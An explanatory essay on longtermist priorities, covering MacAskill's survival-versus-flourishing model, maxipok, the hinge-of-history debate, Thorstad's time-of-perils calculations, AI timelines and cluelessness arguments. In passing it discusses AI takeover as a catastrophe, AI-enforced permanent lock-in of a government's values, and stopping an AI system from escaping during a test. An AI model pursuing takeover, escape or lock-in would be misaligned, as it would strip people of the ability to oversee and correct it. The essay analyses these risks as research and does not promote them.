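Even if valorium exists, different groups may divide the universe's resources. If groups that make valorium control 30% of the star systems and the others make things worth almost nothing, the future achieves about 30% of its potential. Any other share is possible too. People alive today might influence that share without changing the probability of catastrophe, for instance by spreading better values before anyone settles space.

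The same commenter under *Against Maxipok* argues that division among very many groups could support Dichotomy after all. Suppose each group has an independent 20% chance of making valorium. With ten groups, the share that makes it has a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points. With 10,000 groups, the standard deviation is 0.4 points, so nearly every future without a catastrophe has almost the same value, and the main concern is reaching the point of division.

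This is a good objection to the idea that division always spreads outcomes out, but Dichotomy also includes the claim that our actions can't move the clusters. If a change in education or in the design of AI systems raises each group's chance from 20% to 21%, the whole cluster almost certainly moves up by a twentieth. The groups' choices are also unlikely to be independent, since their founders may come from the same few societies and consult the same AI systems. The commenter also suggests that such an average would be hard to influence, which may well be true.

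Forethought's other general objection is that nobody should be confident in any of these theories. Averaging a distribution that has two clusters with one that has many values in the middle produces a distribution with values in the middle. In the world government example, someone with 80% confidence in Dichotomy might expect authoritarian rule to lose no value in the long run if Dichotomy is true, and 5 units if it is false. The expected loss is then 0.2 × 5 = 1, which cancels the gain from removing the risk of extinction. Supporting the world government therefore requires more than 80% confidence in Dichotomy.

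That calculation assumes that a good future is equally valuable whether or not Dichotomy is true. If a good future would be ten times as valuable when Dichotomy is true, the confidence needed to support the world government falls to 29%. Some ways of comparing moral theories make a good future more valuable in this way on the view that valorium is a thousand times better than ordinary goods. Forethought replies that the same reasoning also leads to unacceptable conclusions. Someone who takes that view seriously should also give some weight to a view on which valorium is 100,000 times better, and to even more extreme views. If each hundredfold increase is only ten times less likely, every step adds more to the average than the last, so the average is infinite.

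The objection from division is the stronger of the two, because it doesn't need an agreed way of comparing moral theories. Together, the two objections make strict Dichotomy hard to believe. They are weaker against a version that another commenter under *Against Maxipok* prefers, on which most events that permanently move us away from the best futures would destroy more than 90% of the value. Such events would count as existential catastrophes, so maxipok would already cover them, and a permanent 5% loss would be a rare exception. The commenter also notes that Bostrom offered maxipok only as a rule of thumb, and that we should judge such a rule by how often it leads to good decisions compared with other rules. By that standard, the world government example is one case where maxipok leads to a bad decision, and Forethought still has to show that people who follow a broader rule would do better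 in practice.

### Surviving times flourishing

MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, a series of essays, uses a simpler model to compare the two kinds of work:

Expected value of the future = S × F

S, for surviving, is the probability that nothing this century locks in a nearly worthless future. F, for flourishing, is the expected value of the future if we survive, as a fraction of the value of the best feasible future. "Best feasible" means better than 99.99% of the ways things could realistically go. S corresponds to P above, and F to K.

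MacAskill's illustrative figures are 80% for S and 10% for F, which give the future an expected value of 8% of the best feasible one. Eliminating the risk of catastrophe would raise this to 10%, a gain of 2 points. Making every surviving future as good as the best feasible one would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, which is 36 times as large. Raising F from 10% to just 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk.

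The table applies the same calculation to other figures. The last two rows represent people who are more pessimistic about surviving.

| S | F | Gain from certain survival | Gain from full flourishing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 2 points | 72 points | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25 points | 90.25 points | 361 |
| 65% | 50% | 17.5 points | 32.5 points | 1.9 |
| 10% | 10% | 9 points | 9 points | 1 |
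| 50% | 90% | 45 points | 5 points | 0.11 |

Flourishing offers more room for improvement whenever S is larger than F. A LessWrong commenter on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* objected that nobody who studies AI closely should put the risk of disaster below 10%. MacAskill replied that if F is 10% or less, his argument holds as long as the risk is below 90%. The commenter accepted this but gave a better reason for putting survival first. If solving alignment would probably lead to near-optimal flourishing, F is already high, and the last row of the table applies. The dispute is therefore mainly about F. MacAskill's figure is low because he thinks few possible futures are near-best and society is unlikely to reach one. Someone who expects people with powerful, obedient AI to work out what is good and then do it will put F many times higher.

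Preventing a catastrophe may also be worth less than the model implies, because a world at higher risk of catastrophe may flourish less if it survives. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* gives an example with two equally likely worlds. The well-run world has a flourishing of 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, and the badly run world has a flourishing of 1% and a 38% risk. The averages are 10% and 20%, as in MacAskill's example. But a prevented catastrophe has a 95% chance (38/40) of being in the badly run world. The future saved therefore has an expected flourishing of 1.9%, which makes preventing the catastrophe worth about a fifth of what the averages suggest.

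The fivefold difference comes from assuming that dangerous worlds also tend to be badly governed. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* points out that competition between companies and countries makes AI riskier but has also produced much of humanity's progress, so dangerous worlds might be good ones to save. Others note that the difficulty of alignment may have little to do with how well people run society. MacAskill replies that if one person's effort was what prevented a catastrophe, everyone else must have failed to take an available precaution, which is a bad sign. His reply gives a reason to value preventing catastrophe somewhat less, but doesn't establish how much less.

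### The weak point

A large gap is worth working on only if effort can close some of it. With MacAskill's figures, closing 1% of the survival gap adds 0.02 points, as does closing one part in 3,600 of the flourishing gap. Work on flourishing could therefore be much less tractable and still add as much value, but nobody knows whether it can close even that much of the gap. MacAskill calls tractability the strongest argument against his view, and wrote when he launched the series that "if the argument falls down, it falls down here".

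Forethought's rough guesses are that flourishing is about 100 times as large a problem as survival, and that work on it is 10 to 100 times more neglected but also 10 to 100 times less tractable. The last two factors approximately cancel, so if these guesses were right, work on flourishing would be about 100 times as valuable as work on survival. Forethought concludes only that the two have comparable priority, which is wise given how uncertain the guesses are.

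The argument that work on improving the future is more neglected than work on survival rests on self-interest. Almost everyone wants to avoid dying in a catastrophe, but few people worry that distant generations will make a subtle moral mistake. Forethought calculates that Americans should be willing to pay more than $1 trillion to remove a 0.1% chance of a disaster that would kill them all, and expects some of that money to be spent as the danger becomes obvious. But work on survival could remain badly neglected too. Little of that money has been spent so far, and commenters on the series add that people often fail to protect themselves when protection takes foresight, and that a company that stops dangerous work may not prevent its rivals from doing it.

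Superintelligence might also arrive before a new field devoted to flourishing could achieve anything, since AI safety took many years to become established. Much of the work on flourishing also concerns things that don't exist yet, such as governments around other stars. Forethought answers that AI safety once looked just as hopeless, and that researchers made progress by studying smaller versions of the problem in existing systems. Similarly, rules for mining asteroids could set precedents for settling other star systems, and choosing values for today's AI systems is practice for choosing them for more powerful ones. AI safety's growth in staff and funding is encouraging evidence that a new field can be built, but it doesn't show how much the field has reduced the risk from AI.

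### Reasons to put survival first

Preventing extinction is a relatively clear goal, but measures that reliably promote flourishing are hard to find, as one commenter under *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* points out. Legal rights for digital minds, for example, might protect them from abuse, but such minds could vastly outnumber humans and leave humans without political power. MacAskill agrees that any particular measure might backfire. Survival isn't certain to be good either, but it is usually easier to tell whether a measure makes extinction less likely than whether it makes the distant future wiser.

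Preventing catastrophe is also easier to agree on. The United States, China and Russia might all promise not to do things that could end the world, as a commenter under *Against Maxipok* observes, but they would struggle to agree on which values to make permanent, or even on how to choose them. A group that tried to improve the future in its own way could provoke a race that makes catastrophe more likely. These problems are a strong objection to promoting one vision of the future, but a much weaker objection to measures that keep decisions reversible, because rivals could support those for their own protection. MacAskill opposes planning for one ideal society and favours a state he calls "viatopia", in which risk is low, many moral views can thrive, and people can still choose among many futures.

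Several critics object that surviving this century is not enough. At a steady risk of 0.2% a year, humanity's chance of lasting 5,000 years is about 1 in 22,000. MacAskill answers that later risks reduce the value of work on survival and work on flourishing by the same proportion. If humanity has only an even chance of surviving after 2100, his gains of 2 and 72 points become 1 and 36, so the ratio is unchanged. He adds that lowering later risks would mostly involve making human decisions wiser, which resembles work on flourishing. One critic argues instead that independent settlements on other planets would protect humanity more reliably than any increase in wisdom.

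In practice, the two goals often overlap. In *Discussion Thread*, part of a 2025 online debate about which goal deserves more effort, Peter Wildeford doubted that the goals are as separate as people think, because much of the risk of global catastrophe does not come from literal extinction. For instance, a nuclear war that left survivors could destroy many of the leading democracies, which MacAskill counts as long-term harm even if humanity recovers.

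Some people would put survival first because they think the effects of everything except extinction, including dictatorships and world wars, fade in the long run. Forethought points out that this would not justify maxipok. AI systems that killed everyone could still carry on a civilisation descended from ours. If only the survival of some such civilisation had lasting effects, preventing an AI takeover would lose its priority, a conclusion few defenders of maxipok would welcome.

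A more modest proposal is to secure survival now and leave flourishing to later generations, who will know more and have better tools. This makes sense if they will be as free to choose as we are. But if the AI transition settles who holds power and which values AI systems follow, later generations may not be able to change the future they inherit.

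## Is the present an unusually influential time?

Acting now makes sense if resources do more good today than they would later, even if the present is not the most influential time there will ever be. Some philosophers claim that it is, but that claim is hard to defend. Whether resources do more good today depends on how long their effects last, how dangerous later centuries will be, and how soon the transition to advanced AI comes.

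### The hinge of history

The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history". He thought humanity would survive its most dangerous period if it acted wisely over the next few centuries, and could then spread through the galaxy. Some people hold this view because they think the risk of extinction is unusually high now and will fall later. Others hold it because they think someone will soon invent a technology, most likely superintelligent AI, that lets its owners fix their values in place permanently.

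MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, measures the influence of a time by how much expected good a person can do by spending a unit of resources directly at that time rather than investing it. Missed opportunities count, so someone in 1910 who knew what Hitler would do and could have steered him away from politics was highly influential even if they did nothing. A hunter-gatherer who unknowingly controlled humanity's fate had little influence, because nobody could have recognised the opportunity.

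MacAskill chose this measure because he wanted to know whether altruists should spend their money now or save it. Someone who cares about the next billion years loses very little by waiting two centuries, and in that time their money would grow 17,000-fold at a real return of 5% a year. Spending now is therefore better only if the present is very influential.

He then states a strong form of the hinge claim, that we are among the most influential people, say the top million, out of an astronomical number who will ever live. One of his two arguments against it starts from how unlikely it would seem without other evidence. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, a randomly chosen one has a one in a million trillion chance of being in the top million. With only 100 trillion to come, the chance is still one in 100 million.

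Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about one in 10⁶⁸, yet we believe our eyes when we see it. But if the cards come out in perfect order, we suspect that nobody shuffled them. MacAskill thinks the hinge claim resembles the perfect order, because bad reasoning on our part is a good rival explanation. People notice the events of their own time more than those of other times. In the third century BC, for example, the Chinese statesman Li Si urged his king to conquer the rival states, calling it "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

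To raise a probability from one in 100 million to one in ten, we would need evidence about 10 million times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. For a clinical trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance, that ratio is about three. MacAskill doubts that informal arguments about future technology can provide evidence millions of times stronger than such a trial.

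His other argument is that influence has been growing along with knowledge. Educated Europeans in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms, saw nothing wrong with torture, and could have done nothing about an approaching asteroid. We would rather they had left their money to us. The gap between 1970 and today is smaller, but in 1970 scientists had not yet described nuclear winter, and philosophers had barely begun to study how to value future populations. If knowledge keeps growing, our descendants will probably wish that we had left our money to them.

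MacAskill does think the present is unusual in two ways. Everyone still lives on one planet, where a single person or group can reach the whole of civilisation. Economic growth is also too fast to continue for long, since even 2% a year for 10,000 years would produce 10¹⁹ times today's world economy for every atom in the galaxy. A period when new inventions come quickly is more likely to include the decisive one. But both features will probably still hold in a century or two, so they don't favour spending now over saving until then.

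### Mogensen's reply and MacAskill's change of mind

In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2022) objects that MacAskill addresses a different claim from Parfit's. Parfit thought our time was critical because humanity might not survive it, whereas MacAskill's version assumes a vast future population. Mogensen points out that anyone who knew MacAskill's version was true could stop worrying about extinction.

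Allowing for extinction greatly raises the starting probability. If there is a 10% chance that the 7.7 billion people of the current generation are the last, then there is a 10% chance that one in 7,700 of them is among the million most influential people still to live. The overall chance is therefore at least 0.1 × 1/7,700, or one in 77,000, however large the population might be if humanity survives. That is more than ten trillion times MacAskill's figure of one in a million trillion. The correct method is to calculate the chance for each possible population and average those chances, whereas his figure would follow from dividing a million by the average future population.

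With Mogensen's correction, the odds against the claim are no longer absurdly long, but the correction doesn't make the claim likely. Raising its probability to one in ten would still require evidence more than 8,000 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Almost all of the corrected probability comes from futures in which hardly anyone lives after us. If there is a next century, the correction gives no reason to think that we matter more than the people in it.

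Mogensen's criticism of the argument from growing influence is more serious. The decision today is between spending and investing, but MacAskill compares only how much good direct spending could do at different times. Suppose a unit of money spent directly did 1 unit of good in 1600 and does 100 today, and that investing it at either date does as much good as spending it. Direct spending has become a hundred times more influential, but there is still no reason to prefer saving.

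It is also unclear what counts as investing. MacAskill includes time spent increasing the number of impartial altruists, but he treats shaping a society's values, for instance through religious institutions, as a way people in 1600 might have had direct influence. Much work on AI, such as training young researchers, falls between the two.

In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said he thinks he was wrong to rely on broad historical patterns, which suggest that our time is nothing special and that change will stay gradual. He had since informally compared this approach with reasoning from the causes of particular trends, and found that the second predicted better. In early 2020, for example, people who took the exponential spread of the coronavirus seriously foresaw the pandemic. He also cited solar power and the growth of AI.

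MacAskill also said the evidence about AI had become far stronger. AI systems were doing well on tests of machine learning research, and companies were increasing their investment so fast that AI was moving from a tiny share of the economy to a large one. That shift can happen only once, which is a concrete reason to expect unusually fast progress over the next five to ten years.

This evidence bears more on whether the transition is near than on whether we are the most influential people ever. He admits that his test was informal, and exponential trends that continued are easier to remember than those that stopped. He also acknowledges that superforecasters don't share many of his current views. Still, his early argument relied on the evidence about AI being weak, and anyone using it today would have to account for the much better evidence now available.

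### Influential enough to act

A donor in 2026 only needs to compare the present with times to which they could pass their money, not with the year one million. MacAskill accepts this, but replies that even if the present is enormously influential, it might not be the best time to spend, because the donor could perhaps save the money for an even more influential time.

Suppose a donor could save for 30 years at 5%, multiplying the money by 4.3. Suppose also a 60% chance that by then a catastrophe has happened or someone has settled the outcome, making the savings useless for this purpose. On average the money would then grow only 1.7-fold (4.3 × 0.4), so the donor should spend now if the present is more than 1.7 times as influential as 2056 would be with the outcome still open. This is a modest claim compared with being in the top million out of a trillion trillion.

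This result depends heavily on the 60% figure. If nothing in the coming decades could close off later choices, the donor would need the present to be 4.3 times as influential, and the case for saving would get stronger every year.

### What would make effects last

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by MacAskill, argues that AI could give events short of extinction lasting effects, contrary to the common objection that such effects eventually fade. On that view, empires fall, religions split, and within a few thousand years it hardly matters who won a particular war.

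MacAskill first questions whether extinction is as special as people assume. He thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation on Earth if most other mammals survived, and gives about even odds that aliens would settle our region if no one else did. On these estimates, human extinction would leave our part of the universe empty only about a quarter of the time. In the other cases, the value lost or gained depends on whether the replacements would do better or worse than us, which is as hard to judge as the effect of a change in human values.

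Societies have always changed, partly because rulers die, children disagree with their parents, inventions upset old arrangements and foreigners invade. AI could weaken all of these causes. A dominant government could train an AI system to understand and enforce a constitution, and give it command of a largely automated army and police force. The government could store copies of the system in many places so that nobody could destroy them all. If later versions drifted from their purpose, it could load the original to check them and settle disputes about what the constitution meant. Rival states could enforce a treaty in the same way, provided each could inspect the other's machines.

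Rulers might also avoid death, for example by copying their minds into computers. MacAskill imagines Stalin doing this in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. A subtler regime could design its citizens, most of whom might be AI systems, to approve of it, which would leave it with little need for police.

Control of space could become permanent even without a dictator. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles them first can keep them. Settlement could happen early. MacAskill estimates that the sun's total energy output over minutes or hours would be enough to send small probes to every star in the Milky Way and to other galaxies.

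A government doesn't need all these tools at the start. One that is secure for ten years can use that time to make itself secure for the next 20, then for another 40, and so on. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If each period carries a 10% chance of failure, the government has a 35% chance of surviving ten periods, or about 10,000 years, and a 6% chance of surviving 27, or more than a billion years. However, its annual risk of failure has to halve with each period, which no past government has managed.

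Some of the technologies might unsettle societies instead. A commenter on Forethought's *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better* argues that beings who can redesign themselves and their successors would bring instability. That seems right if many people use the technology for different ends, at least until one group wins or they agree on rules. A single government that controlled the technology would find it easier to keep society stable. History gives little evidence about which situation is more likely, except that rulers have often tried to stay in power and suppress rival beliefs.

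MacAskill's own estimate is more moderate than these scenarios. He expects the variance in the value of the future to shrink by about a third this century (a fall of about 18% in the standard deviation), mostly through events other than human extinction or an AI takeover. Most of the uncertainty would remain in 2100, so later generations would still have a great deal to decide. But if civilisation lasts for millions of centuries, a third is far more than the average century's share.

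### If the danger never passes

Preventing a catastrophe this century is worth much less if another one is likely to follow. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, shows how much less. He starts with a model in which every century has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then

v × (1 − r) / r

At a risk of 20% per century, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving the first century, 64% of surviving two, 51% of surviving three, and so on. These chances add up to 4, so the expected future is worth four centuries. At a risk of 0.1% per century, it is worth 999 centuries.

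Now suppose someone lowers this century's risk from 20% to 19% but the risk in each later century stays at 20%. If humanity survives this century, it gains an expected five centuries, counting this one. Lowering the risk by one percentage point is therefore worth 0.05 of a century, and removing the whole 20% would gain one century. If the risk were 2% in every century, survival would be worth 50 centuries and a percentage point would be worth half a century, ten times as much. People who think humanity is in great danger in every century should therefore value each percentage point of safety today less than people who think the danger is always low.

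Assuming that later centuries are more valuable than earlier ones only slightly strengthens the case for reducing risk. If a century's value is proportional to the square of its number, cutting this century's 20% risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 times the value of the present century, compared with 0.1 times without growth. Without growth, cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century is worth only five-ninths of the present century's value.

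The result is very different if the risk is high now but soon falls to a very low level, an assumption philosophers call the time of perils. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one, surviving this century is worth 1,000 centuries. Reducing this century's risk by one percentage point is then worth ten centuries, 200 times its value under a constant risk. The table gives the benefit, in centuries, of cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18%. Thorstad calculated the figures, except those for a danger that lasts one century, which come from applying his formula.

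| Risk per century after the danger | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 200 | 160 | 82 | 27 | 3.0 |

The benefit can be enormous only if the danger is short and the later risk is tiny. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% daily chance of death and can expect a long life if they survive. It makes sense for the one whose danger lasts a weekend to put great effort into surviving, but the one whose danger lasts a year will almost certainly die whatever they do and would be wiser to enjoy the days they have.

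### Why the risk might fall

The astronomer Carl Sagan hoped that humanity's wisdom would catch up with its power. Thorstad replies that nobody has explained how wisdom could reduce the risk by a factor of hundreds. Greater unity between countries would help, for example, because a government that cared about all of humanity would try harder to prevent extinction than one that cared only about its own citizens. But unity would give a country with 5% of the world's population only 20 times as many people to protect, and China and India, which each have more than 15%, fewer than seven times as many.

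Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that as people get richer, they should spend a growing share of their wealth on safety, because they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose by dying, as in Jones's model. In Aschenbrenner's model, this spending can eventually drive the risk towards zero. Thorstad thinks this is among the best arguments, but he objects that the model treats consumption as the source of the danger, when the greatest risks come from new technology. Safety technology can be dangerous too, since a machine that pushes asteroids away from Earth could also push them towards it. The model also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, which they rarely do when most of the benefit goes to other countries and later generations.

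Thorstad sets aside the argument that matters most for AI, which is that AI itself could end the danger. An AI system that does what its makers intend might detect engineered viruses, prevent wars and stop anyone from building a hostile rival. A report by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, lists 18 premises that this argument might need. They include the claims that developers can build such an AI before something else destroys humanity, that it could deal with every other serious threat, and that the long future afterwards would be good.

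If the 18 premises were independent and each had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all of them were true would be 15%. At 80% each, it would be 2%. These figures are probably too low, because an AI able to prevent pandemics would probably be good at preventing other disasters too, and Rethink Priorities accepts that some of the premises may be unnecessary. It still thinks a low probability for the whole argument is reasonable.

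The argument can matter even if risk is unlikely to fall after this century. Suppose someone is 99% confident that the risk will stay at 20% per century, and gives a 1% chance that it will fall to 0.01% after this one. If it does fall, reducing this century's risk by one percentage point is worth 100 centuries. Averaged over both cases, the reduction is worth about 1.05 centuries, some 20 times its value under constant risk. Nearly all of that comes from the 1% possibility, so people who distrust large conclusions drawn from small probabilities will want better evidence that AI can make the future safe.

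An authority strong enough to prevent every catastrophe for thousands of centuries might also be impossible to remove, even if it became tyrannical. Thorstad's model gives each century the same value, but long survival under a cruel government could have little value, or even negative value. Low later risk is therefore a great benefit only if the future is also worth having.

Even with a constant risk, though, the benefit of safety is substantial. Reducing the risk by one percentage point gains five-hundredths of a century, or five years of life for the whole of humanity. Thorstad accepts that reducing the risk may be valuable and denies only that its value must be astronomical. His argument also does not affect calculations such as Jones's, which justify spending on safety by counting only people alive today.

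### How near the transition is

Measured progress in AI has been fast. METR, a research organisation, compares AI systems by the length of the software tasks they can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gives this length as about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. By May 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. These tasks are well defined and have clear tests of success, unlike the work in many jobs.

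AI systems also do a growing share of AI research, which could speed up progress further. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. The company used its own models to make these ratings. In a more independent test, described in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both sets of results.

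Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive differ by decades, partly because forecasters define it differently. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, a blog post, gives a 25% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. In July 2026, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected the first general AI system in 2032. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, and a median date of 2050 if so. The panel's demanding definition requires AI to outperform nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. People who think of AI as a normal technology also expect its effects on society to lag well behind its abilities.

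### If the transition is decades away

Whether to spend now or save depends heavily on which forecast is right. Suppose for simplicity that money can help improve the transition only until highly capable AI arrives, and is equally useful at any time before then. On the blog post's forecast, there is a 25% chance that such AI will not have arrived by 2045. Money saved until then at 5% a year would grow 2.5-fold, so a dollar saved would do as much good, on average, as about 63 cents spent now. On the panel's forecast, there is a roughly 60% chance that it will not have arrived by 2050. Money saved until then would grow 3.2-fold, so a dollar saved would do as much good as about $1.90 spent now.

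A dollar may be more or less useful if it is saved, though. By 2050 researchers will know much more about the systems they have to make safe, so each dollar would achieve more. But if AI safety attracts far more funding by then, the cheapest opportunities will have gone. Either effect could be large enough to change whether it is better to spend now or save. Someone who is unsure when the transition will come has reason to spend some money now and save some, since only people who act early can help if it comes early.

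Long timelines also change which work is worth doing. Before about 2012, hardly anyone knew that deep learning, the method behind today's systems, would drive progress in AI, so detailed safety work on other methods could easily have been wasted. General ideas lasted better. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* shaped much of the debate about AI, although MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he attended seminars for it in 2012 and 2013 and found them frustrating because he thought they would have little effect. If the transition is 30 years away, training researchers, developing general ideas and building institutions that can adapt are likely to do more good than fixing flaws in models that companies will replace within a year.

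## Can we tell which actions improve the odds?

High stakes make mistakes more harmful as well as successes more valuable. In the running example, lowering the risk by one percentage point is worth 5 units, and raising it by one point loses 5. An action with a 60% chance of lowering the risk by one point and a 40% chance of raising it by one point therefore has an expected value of 3 − 2 = 1 unit. If the two chances were equal, the expected value would be zero.

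The size of each effect matters as much as its probability. If the same action raises the risk by two points when it goes wrong, its expected value is 3 − 4 = −1, even though it will probably help.

Finding out whether an action helps or harms can be worth more than the action itself. If an action has a 60% chance of adding 5 units of value and a 40% chance of removing 5, its expected value is 1. If research could settle in advance which would happen, people would act only when acting helps, and the expected value would rise to 3. For an action with even odds, it would rise from 0 to 2.5.

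Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, writes in a footnote to *Success without dignity* that essentially all attempts to make this century go better also risk making it go a lot worse. One of his examples is working for an AI company, which might make its systems safer but might also speed up AI development. He is also less than 95% confident that aligned AI would be better than misaligned AI, partly because nobody knows what humans would do with obedient machines.

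Doubt about whether an action reduces the risk and doubt about whether reducing it is good both lower the action's expected value. Suppose someone is 60% sure that an action lowers the risk and 90% sure that avoiding the catastrophe would be better, and thinks avoiding it would do as much harm if they are wrong as good if they are right. The action is then worth 80% of what it would be worth if they were certain that avoiding the catastrophe is better. Karnofsky still favours acting, because he thinks the outcome is open enough for many modest improvements to help.

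### Effects that balance and effects that don't

In *Cluelessness*, Greaves (2016) asks whether anyone can judge an action by its consequences when most of them are unpredictable. Her example is helping an old lady across the road. Helping her slightly changes other people's journeys, and some of those people will conceive a child that day. A difference of a few seconds changes which sperm fertilises the egg, so a different child is born, and everything that child does is a consequence of the decision to help.

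These effects don't fade with time, and they are unlikely to cancel out. If an action has 10,000 later effects, each equally likely to add or remove one unit of value, the total will on average be about 80 units from zero. With a million effects, it will be about 800 units away. So nobody can know whether helping the old lady makes history better.

Greaves argues that we can still know that helping the old lady is better in expectation. Helping her might lead to the birth of a murderous dictator in the next century, but so might failing to help her, and we have no reason to think either is more likely. These possibilities cancel out in the comparison, so the benefit to the old lady decides it.

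This reasoning relies on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when the evidence favours none of them. The philosopher James Lenman rejects the principle, and it can give contradictory answers. Someone who knows only that a book has a single-coloured cover could put the chance of red at one half by dividing the possibilities into red and not red, or at one tenth by listing ten colours. Greaves replies that this rules out only an unrestricted version of the principle. We still need something like the principle to give a coin of unknown fairness a 50% chance of landing heads.

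In other cases, there are arguments on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness. Giving out mosquito nets saves children from malaria, for instance, but it also changes the size of the population for generations. There are serious arguments that the world has too many people and that it has too few, and they differ too much for us to assume they cancel out. The effect on the population could be good or bad, and it could matter more than the lives the nets save. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that the problem is worse than she thinks.

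There are specific reasons to expect both good and bad effects from many attempts to make AI safer. Better safety methods may prevent accidents, but they may also make AI more useful and bring investors and rivals into the race. The fact that both effects are possible doesn't mean that this work is as likely to do harm as good.

Greaves explores the idea that people in this position should hold a range of probabilities. Suppose a project will either lower the risk by one point or raise it by one point, and the evidence supports any probability from 45% to 65% that it will lower the risk. The project's expected value then ranges from −0.5 to +1.5 units. Under a permissive rule, an option is acceptable unless some alternative is better at every probability in the range, so both funding the project and doing nothing are acceptable. Under a strict rule, an option is unacceptable if an alternative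 is better at even one probability, so neither is acceptable.

The alternative is to choose a single best guess. If that guess is 55%, the project is worth 0.5 units and the decision is easy. Greaves accepts that this orthodox approach may be correct, although it doesn't explain why such decisions feel uncomfortable.

### Outcomes that nobody has listed

To use Greaves's range, we still have to know which outcomes to assign probabilities to. Anthony DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that we can't conceive of many relevant futures, and that we conceive of the others too vaguely to value them precisely. "AI takes over", for example, covers worlds with no sentient beings and worlds with vast numbers of them.

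An impartial altruist cares about the welfare of every being for all time, so almost no detail of how the future unfolds is safe to ignore. This differs from betting on a die, where the bettor can ignore nearly everything about how it falls because only the top face matters.

DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, reduces the argument to three premises:

- Preferring one action to another on impartial grounds requires a reason to expect that an ideal reasoner, who could add up all the consequences, would give it the higher expected value.
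- If our picture of the consequences is too coarse, we have no such reason, and the two actions are incomparable.
- Our picture of any pair of actions is in fact that coarse.

It follows that impartial concern for total consequences never justifies choosing one action over another, so it can't justify working to reduce the risk from AI. DiGiovanni thinks honesty and compassion still matter, and can guide people who have no idea how their actions will affect the distant future.

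His evidence for the last premise is partly that people who try to do the most good have repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed their conclusions. For example, the vast number of potential future lives seems to favour speed, but as Bostrom argued, it favours safety far more.

Past reversals are a reason for humility, but they don't show that our estimates are useless. If there is a 30% chance that some undiscovered consideration turns a benefit into an equally large harm, the expected benefit falls to 40% of its original size. It reaches zero only if the chance of a reversal is 50%. DiGiovanni would object that any figure such as 30% is arbitrary. Much of the dispute is about whether a rough guess is better than no number.

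### Replies to the argument from unawareness

DiGiovanni lists MacAskill among the people who reply that unknown effects should cancel in expectation, since we don't know whether they are good or bad. He answers that not knowing this doesn't mean the effects balance exactly. Discovering one new effect should also change what we expect of the others, which would upset any balance we had assumed. This answer is convincing where we have partial evidence about the unknown effects, but much less so for effects like those of a few seconds' delay.

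Another reply is that the argument would make everyday decisions impossible, because we never foresee all their consequences either. DiGiovanni thinks we can trust our judgement when we understand deeply how something works and have also succeeded consistently at similar tasks. He thinks we have neither the understanding nor the track record for civilisations after superintelligence. Preventing an AI system from escaping during a test seems closer to the everyday case, since engineers can see whether their measures work, but this doesn't tell them whether those measures improve the next billion years.

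*The Train to Arbitraryland*, by Jim Buhler, suggests looking for the point at which preferences stop being justified. It starts with a simple case, a button that is certain to cause a catastrophe, then adds uncertainty and ways of backfiring one at a time. The argument from unawareness works only if preferences stop being justified before we reach any real decision. Buhler doesn't claim to have found a real decision in which a preference is still justified, but the exercise could show where the argument is weakest.

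A more practical reply is that we may as well assume the argument is wrong, because if it is right we have no good reason to choose any action over another. *A case for ignoring unawareness* calls this a natural response but grants that DiGiovanni makes some convincing points against it. One is that people have reasons to act besides total consequences. If those reasons remain when the impartial ones disappear, people should act on them, so whether the argument is right does make a practical difference.

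In August 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum held an essay competition for critiques of the argument, judged by DiGiovanni, Mogensen and Jesse Clifton. The competition drew 76 entries, and Elliott Thornley won first prize (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*). The judges withheld a larger prize of up to $50,000 because no entry had significantly changed their minds. Their verdict carries some weight, although DiGiovanni was judging critiques of his own work.

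Thornley argues that an option can be worse than a lottery between other options, even when we can't compare it directly with any of them. To illustrate, each column below gives expected values under a different set of probabilities, and we can't say which set is right.

| Policy on access to powerful AI | If openness is the main danger | If secrecy is the main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict access | +10 | −10 |
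| Open access | −10 | +10 |
| An ineffective compromise | −1 | −1 |
| A coin flip between restricting and opening | 0 | 0 |

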